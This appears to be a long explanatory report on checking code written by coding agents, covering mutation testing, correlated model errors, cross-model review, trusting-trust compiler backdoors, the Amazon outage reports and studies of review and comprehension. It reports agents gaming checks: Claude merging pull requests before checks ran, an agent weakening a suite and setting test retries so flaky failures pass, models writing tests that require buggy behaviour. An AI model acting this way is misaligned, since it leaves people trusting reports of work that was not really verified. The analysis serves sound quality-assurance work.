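A test suite can give false confidence even when none of its tests are rigged. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) is a programmer's account of a social app for which Claude wrote 154 tests. None of them submitted a post, which is the main thing people do with the app. The test file for posts had 11 tests, but they only checked that pages appeared. Claude mostly tested whatever feature it had just built, and it had built posting weeks earlier.

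Meiklejohn also found pull requests that Claude had merged in the few seconds before the automatic checks started. The team in the invented example should therefore confirm that the tests finished on each of the 140 commits before relying on the absence of failures.

### Measuring what a rewritten suite can catch

Many teams judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. But a test can run a line without detecting a wrong result, and the expected result written into the test can itself be wrong. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) reports 623 cases in which the expected result in a model-written test contradicted the reference program, and notes that coverage alone doesn't reveal them.

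Mutation testing measures whether the tests notice faults. A tool makes one small change to a copy of the program, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" or deleting a line. It then runs the suite. If a test fails, the suite has caught this seeded defect. The tool discards the copy and repeats the process with a different change. The mutation score is

score = faults caught / (faults planted − changes that have no effect)

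In the invented example, the team runs the old suite on the last trusted version and the rewritten suite on the current one, and both pass. It then plants 200 faults in functions that the agent didn't change, so that both versions get the same faults, and runs the suites again. The old suite catches 164 faults (82%) and the rewritten one catches 118 (59%).

| | Rewritten suite catches it | Rewritten suite misses it |
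|---|---|---|
| Old suite catches it | 112 | 52 |
| Old suite misses it | 6 | 30 |

If real faults were as easy to catch as the planted ones, the rewritten suite would miss 41% of them, compared with 18% for the old suite. The team can start with the 52 faults that only the old suite caught. If 31 of them are in the refund code, for example, the team should restore the old refund tests first. The scores don't show why the agent weakened the suite, and it may have done so by accident.

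Some planted changes have no effect on the program's behaviour, so no test can catch them. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) built careful test suites for 224 programming problems, but the average score was only 86.1%, partly for this reason. If 12 of the invented team's 200 changes have no effect, leaving them out raises its scores to 87% and 63%.

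A high mutation score also doesn't show that the expected results are right. In the invented example, a test might require the wrongly rounded tax that the current version charges and still detect most faults planted in the calculation. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that models given faulty code sometimes wrote tests that required the faulty behaviour. Coverage was then only weakly related to how well the tests found bugs.

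### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Stanford Law School's warning about shared blind spots is based on the idea that human testers are useful because their assumptions and mistakes differ from the programmer's. The argument is plausible, but how much it matters depends on how often models make the same mistakes.

Researchers asked a similar question about people long before coding agents existed. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program independently. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance.

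Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 programs, written in three languages by agents from several companies, on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points, when the specification needed the smallest circle that contains them.

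Ron and colleagues also grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote on each input, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But much of the gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs, the worst of which failed 10,469 times. The worst group of three still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

Nogueira and colleagues measured shared failures across twelve models. Suppose two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of the same T tests. If their failures are independent, the expected number of tests that both fail is

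F₁ × F₂ / T

If failures were independent, two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests would share one failure on average. In the study, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than independence would predict. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

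Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some agreement above 33% is expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

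### Whether to use a different model

These results are mostly about models that write code or answer questions, but *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested models as reviewers, on 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors. Two sessions of the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while sessions of different models shared 37% to 46%. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%.

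Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the mixed pair's result is weaker evidence for using different models than it seems. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A single review by GPT-5.4 also wasn't significantly better than one by a fresh session of Opus. The data are weak too, because a program matched the findings to the planted errors and nobody checked its results by hand.

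Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found that a different model can even make the code worse. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex, running GPT-5.5, solve 116 programming puzzles. A reviewer then read each solution, without running it, and returned a corrected version. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests:

| Who wrote the program | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
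|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Codex improved its own programs a lot when it reviewed them, but when it reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13. The reviewer's skill seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the code.

Defenders of automated checks reply that a fixed outside reference matters more than who does the review. If a test has the correct expected result, it catches the error whoever runs it. StrongDM's holdout scenarios and Abenhaïm's frozen specification apply this idea.

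*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) provides some direct evidence for the defenders. Five models wrote programs for tasks from three collections, and the study kept programs with faults that were fairly hard to detect. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote first, from the task description. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't remove the difference. A team could therefore improve its tests just by keeping the current code away from the model that writes them.

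Even so, the better tests missed three-quarters of the faults. A model can misread a task description whether or not it has seen the code. The agents that calculated the wrong circle all had the same written specification, and some other agents failed because it was ambiguous about how to compare angles. Similarly, a machine-checked proof doesn't help if the specification is too weak.

The best reference therefore doesn't depend on any model's interpretation. In the invented example, the team could ask its accountant to work out the tax on 20 past orders by hand, without seeing what the current version charges. If each order includes several items, comparing the two sets of figures would probably reveal the rounding error, and any agent could run the comparison. The evidence supports getting references like this before paying for a second model.

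### Tools that change the result

Even with protected tests, a team depends on the tools that build the program and run the tests. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described an extreme form of this problem. A compiler, which translates the source code people read into the machine code a computer runs, could secretly add a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program.

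Anyone who read that compiler's source code could find the trick. To hide it, Thompson relied on the fact that programmers often use one version of a compiler to build the next. He made his compiler also detect its own source code and add the trick to each new version. He could then delete the trick from the source, and every new compiler would still contain it. He concluded that reading a program's source code can't establish trust in it if the tools that built it are untrustworthy.

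David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, published an answer in 2005 that he called diverse double-compiling. Suppose a team distrusts compiler A but has its source code, along with a second compiler, B, that other people wrote:

1. Use B to build A's source code. This gives a new compiler, A₁.
2. Use A₁ to build the same source code again. This gives A₂.
3. Use the distrusted compiler A to build that source code. This gives A₃.
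4. Compare A₂ and A₃ bit by bit.

A₁ will usually contain different machine code from A, because B translates programs in its own way. But if A matches its source code, A and A₁ should behave the same, so A₂ and A₃ should be identical. If A contains Thompson's trick, A₃ will contain it but A₂ won't.

Compiler B can have its own faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. De Moura's proposal to check proofs with several independently written kernels uses similar reasoning. Wheeler's method also requires a compiler that produces identical output each time it builds the same source. A match only shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read that source.

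A coding agent is much more likely to have changed a build script or a test setting than to have planted a trick in a compiler. For most teams, the practical answer is to rebuild the program in a clean environment:

1. Set up a new machine that the agent has never used, without copying any saved build files from the old one. Install the compiler and testing tools from their publishers, in the versions the team used before the agent's first night.
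2. Build the last trusted version and compare it with the copy the team kept. If they match, the new machine is working properly.
3. Build the current version, using the old build scripts with only the changes that somebody has read. Download the three new packages from their official source.
4. Run the protected tests on this build, and compare it with the program that customers are using.

Two builds of the same source code may differ even without tampering, because many tools put the time or a folder name into the finished program. The team has to remove these differences before a mismatch can be evidence of tampering.

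In the invented example, a test for simultaneous refunds fails about half the time on the clean machine but nearly always passes on the team's usual test server. The agent had set that server to try each failing test up to five times and report success if any attempt passed. All five attempts fail only 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% of the time, so the server reports success in the other 97% of runs. Neither the program nor the test had changed, so comparing them with their old versions wouldn't have revealed the problem.

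A clean rebuild can't find a fault in the source code or in one of the new packages, because both builds would contain it.

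## What skipping review costs in failures and in understanding

Many companies already release code that nobody has read, so their experience ought to show what happens when teams skip review. Unread changes might break more often, and a team might lose its understanding of the software, which would matter most when somebody has to repair it. Engineers argue about both effects, but researchers have measured the loss of understanding much more directly than the failures.

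### The Amazon outages

According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AI coding tools had caused at least two recent outages at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The report, which is disputed, linked one of them, in December 2025, to Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro. That outage lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget (*13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*).

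Amazon replied that the December outage came from "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon said the second outage never happened.

Amazon argues that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same trouble with those permissions. That may well be true, but excessive permissions do no harm until a person or a program uses them. The argument explains why the damage was possible, but not what the agent did. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

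The second dispute began in March 2026, after four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one of them kept shoppers from the checkout, their accounts and product prices for six hours. The Financial Times had seen two versions of a document for a meeting about the incidents. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, but that reference was removed before the meeting. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

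Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

The two accounts of the causes could both be literally true. Amazon's denial covers a few outages within one week, while the deleted phrase described a pattern over several months. "AI-assisted" is also broader than "AI-written", because an engineer can take an agent's advice and type the change by hand.

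The accounts of the approval rule are harder to reconcile. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary restrictions on about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that changes to these systems needed two reviews. If the restrictions applied to all changes there, whether written by people or AI, Amazon could truthfully deny having a rule about AI, but the Financial Times described a different rule.

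Amazon told The Register that it had "not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools", but Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* quotes The Register as saying the company provided no data to check. Amazon could settle much of the question by publishing figures.

Neither side has described a case in which an agent's change went live without anyone reading it and then failed. Amazon already had ordinary code review, as The Decoder notes, so if AI-assisted changes did cause the outages, colleagues may have approved them first. Amazon attributes the fault to advice that an engineer followed, which a reviewer might never have seen. The outages are therefore weak evidence for or against reading code, and better evidence for limiting what an agent, or an engineer following its advice, can do to a live system.

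### How much review teams skip

Telemetry (records that tools collect automatically) covers far more changes than any one company's incidents. Most of it measures how often people skip review. Faros reports that changes merged without review rose by 31.3%. It sells software for measuring engineering teams to managers worried about this kind of trend, so it has an interest in the finding.

Research without that interest gives a less alarming picture. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024, before agents were in use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests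 that a few very active contributors account for most of the skipped reviews.

The people it calls fleet operators, apparently those who run many agents at once, are the exception. Other people reviewed fewer than 30% of fleet operators' pull requests, or about 40% counting only projects that stayed active throughout. The rate was already only about 50% in early 2024. Some of these developers seem to have worked without much review before they had agents, so comparing their failures with everyone else's would partly reflect that habit.

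*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people made with AI closed without an explicit review, and 67.5% came from contributors with no ownership of the code they were changing. Contributors with little ownership got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, whereas the reverse was true when people worked without AI. Lightly reviewed changes therefore often came from people who had little reason to know the code. The study didn't track which changes later broke.

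### One company's revert rate

He and colleagues did look at what happened after merging. As the account of human review above mentioned, reverts and later fixes stayed about level at their company while reviewers became overloaded. The full figures show how much the company changed without a visible jump in faults:

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
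| Lines in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests that were merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written work, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. If unread code were disastrous, some of the damage should have shown up in the reverts or bug fixes across 196,212 pull requests.

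These totals could still hide a moderate difference between reviewed and unreviewed changes. Suppose, with invented rates, that 1% of reviewed changes need reverting and 2% of unreviewed ones do. The company's overall rate would be 0.89 × 1% + 0.11 × 2% = 1.11% at the start, with 11% of changes unreviewed, and 0.68 × 1% + 0.32 × 2% = 1.32% at the end, with 32% unreviewed. The overall rate would rise by only about a fifth, even though unreviewed changes fail twice as often. Better tests or the spread of automated review could easily cancel out that rise.

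The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate stays flat. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while pull requests rose 1.8 times. Across the company, merged pull requests rose 3.1 times, and customers are affected by the total number of failures, whatever share of changes fail.

The comparison between AI-written and other changes also doesn't show how unread changes differ from read ones, because an AI-written change at this company was about as likely as any other to get a human review, after allowing for author, month and size. The company may also have applied its AI label mostly to safer work. He et al. say that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or maintainability, and they claim only evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

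### Linking a review to a later failure

To find out whether unread code fails more often, researchers would need to know which changes somebody read and which later caused failures. A company could look up both, at least roughly, but a simple comparison could still give the wrong answer because developers tend to skip review on changes that look safe and ask for it on changes that worry them.

Suppose that review halves the failure rate of every kind of change, and that a team reviews 1,000 changes and skips another 1,000. All the numbers here are invented:

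| | Low-risk changes | Failures | High-risk changes | Failures | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 200 | 1 (0.5%) | 800 | 40 (5%) | 4.1% |
| Not reviewed | 900 | 9 (1%) | 100 | 10 (10%) | 1.9% |

Overall, the reviewed changes fail more than twice as often as the unreviewed ones, even though review lowered the failure rate for both kinds of change. A manager who saw only the last column might abolish review. In other data, the same problem could exaggerate the benefit of review, for instance if the developers who skip it are also careless in other ways.

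In a 2014 study of three open-source projects (Qt, VTK and ITK), cited by He and colleagues, McIntosh and colleagues linked lower review coverage to more defects after release. But people had written the code, and the researchers compared whole components. A component that gets little review may be neglected in other ways too. No published study seems to have linked the review status of individual agent-written changes to their later failures.

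A company could run that study by choosing a class of changes it is willing to merge without human review, assigning a reviewer to a random half, and counting the failures in each half some months later. If 1% of the reviewed changes and 2% of the others fail, it would need about 2,300 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could collect enough in three weeks if every pull request qualified. The main difficulty is that no responsible company would leave payment or login code unread for an experiment, and review probably matters most for that code. The reviewers would also have to read the changes, since approving them without looking would make the two groups almost the same.

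### Understanding code that an agent wrote

Understanding is easier to test, because researchers can ask people about the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two assistants, both running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the files and gave only general snippets of five lines or fewer, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

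The students had 50 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell them that a test would follow. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. Some questions were about which functions the code contained, and others were about what a snippet was for or how the website would change if the snippet changed. Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add three features, including a reset button and a new way to win, and everyone used the limited chatbot for this part.

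Students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately than students with the chatbot, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions about their own programs. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student with the agent scored below nearly 80% of the students with the chatbot.

The agent group's advantage mostly disappeared on the later task, because those students started with better code but understood it less. Among students whose first programs were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them. A team that had to continue nine nights of agents' work without the agents would be in a similar position.

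With the agent, students who knew little about web programming submitted first versions as accurate as those of students who knew a lot, but understood them less. With the chatbot, the stronger students also wrote better programs. A manager who judges understanding by results would therefore learn less about it once a team starts using agents. One student said, "I didn't have to think at all." Many students recognised that they understood less but still preferred the agent.

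The study also suggests that reading diffs may not be enough to solve the problem. Seven students accepted the agent's edits file by file and averaged 0.777 on the questions, which was below the chatbot group's average but above the 0.615 of the six whose edits went in automatically when they sent another prompt. Those seven had also scored higher on the background quiz, so reading may not explain the whole difference. Clicking "accept" on each file is a weak form of reading, though. Tracing a refund from start to finish or explaining a module to colleagues takes more thought, but nobody in the study tried either method.

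The participants were students who had about two hours to work on one small website. The comparison group also had some AI help, so the study doesn't compare using an agent with using no AI. By 2026, GPT-4.1 was far behind the best coding models. A better agent would presumably produce a more accurate first version, but that alone probably wouldn't help anyone remember what was in it.

Balepur and colleagues distinguish this kind of understanding from learning, which means gaining skills that a person can use on other programs. They cite a 2026 Anthropic study by Shen and Tamkin as evidence that AI assistance can also harm learning. An experienced engineer might keep all their skills and still know nothing about the 38,000 lines in the invented example. A few days of careful reading would help that engineer, but would do little for someone who never learned to follow a program.

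Asking an AI to explain the unread code may not help much either. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people read code snippets with or without AI assistance and answered four questions about each. They got all four right 50.0% of the time with AI and 58.3% without it, but the planned analysis found no significant effect on accuracy. The experiment also measured mental effort by timing people's reactions to a signal while they worked. Their reactions were 11.2% slower with AI, which means they were working harder, but they didn't report a heavier workload. A team that uses an AI guide to catch up on its code should therefore test what people know, because they may feel that reading has become easier when it hasn't.

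### A healthcare platform whose operator couldn't read the code

The strongest case against the need to understand code comes from Ferris and Bonilla's study of a platform that runs a healthcare practice's scheduling, payroll and note-taking. Its operator had no formal training in software engineering and built it with coding agents. She couldn't have written it herself, and reading every line was not a realistic way for her to control it. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

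Ferris and Bonilla also offer a historical argument for her approach. Programmers once wrote machine code by hand. When FORTRAN, an early programming language, began generating it for them, checking every instruction became less practical, and engineers turned to test suites, proofs and comparisons between compilers. Almost nobody today knows which machine instructions their program runs, and software companies manage well enough. But as they point out, a compiler translates exact instructions, while an agent guesses what somebody meant and may change its own tests. The history shows that people can rely on code they don't read, but it took decades of work on compilers to make that reasonable.

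#### Where she kept control

The operator let agents write the code and do most of the technical review, but kept the important decisions for herself. She approved or revised the plan for each feature before an agent started. After the tests ran and a separate agent reviewed the change, she tried it on a private copy of the platform. Nothing reached the live system until she approved it, and the coding agents had no access to live data.

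She also controlled what the agents would remember. They read a rulebook at the start of each new session and could suggest lessons to add, but she decided which ones went in. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question, without showing any model the others' answers, and then chose for herself.

She was also strict about tests. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said. For each new test for a fault, she had the fault recreated to confirm that the test would fail. She arrived at this idea, which is the basis of seeded defects, through trial and error.

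Ferris and Bonilla compared her collection of checks with four outside lists of security requirements that nobody had consulted while building it. The checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82.1%. That is impressive for someone without training, though the agents may well have learned these public lists during their own training. The other 15 items remain uncovered on a platform that handles patients' information, and the comparison doesn't show whether the checks for the 69 items work.

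#### What went wrong

Most of the trouble came from things she couldn't see by trying the platform. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure.

Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform has 100 checks, 20 silently stop running, and 76 of the other 80 pass. The report would show a pass rate of 95% (76/80), though only 76 of the 100 checks passed. If ten more checks stopped, including the four failing ones, the rate would rise to 100% (70/70), even though fewer checks had run.

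In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a long but legitimate job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, disrupting the practice's work. It would have been better if the monitor could only send a warning.

An engineer might have made any of these mistakes, and many companies don't discover that their backups are useless until they need one. But an engineer could have read the backup monitor's code and seen what it measured. The operator had to wait for outside evidence or ask another agent, and her reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code.

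Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that the platform was secure, that it complied with health-privacy law, or that this way of working reduced defects. It is one case, and the operator helped create the process she was describing. Still, she ran software for a real practice without reading its code, which some supporters of human review would have called impossible.

She still had to know what each check had observed, what conclusions its result could support, and what the result would automatically trigger. For a backup, she had to know that a finished copying job doesn't mean somebody has successfully restored the data. She could learn this without knowing how to program, and anyone responsible for unread code should probably know at least this much.

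### What each side should concede

Supporters of human review can't yet show that unread agent code fails more often. The Amazon outages don't show it, and the figures from He and colleagues make a very large effect unlikely, at least at a company with automated review and for faults it notices quickly. Supporters also shouldn't assume that approving code creates understanding. Students who accepted edits one file at a time still knew less than those who wrote the code, so a colleague who approves a long diff without comment has probably learned very little.

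Skipping review causes a loss of understanding that revert rates don't measure. People who are content to skip it also need to explain who will repair the software when the agent can't. The healthcare operator could ask an agent to fix a fault, but if it failed repeatedly or its provider had an outage, she would have to hire somebody who had never seen the code. Going back to an older version would help only if the fault was recent.

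Both sides could then compare the time it takes to read the code with the consequences of not having read it. In the invented example, reading the 3,800 riskiest lines takes about nine and a half hours at the speed assumed earlier. Suppose an urgent repair in that code takes two hours for someone who understands it and ten for someone who doesn't. Reading the code first would save eight hours per repair, more than making up for the reading time by the second repair, even before counting the harm a longer outage does to customers. For the help pages, where a fault can wait until Monday and an agent can probably fix it, the team may never recover the time spent reading.
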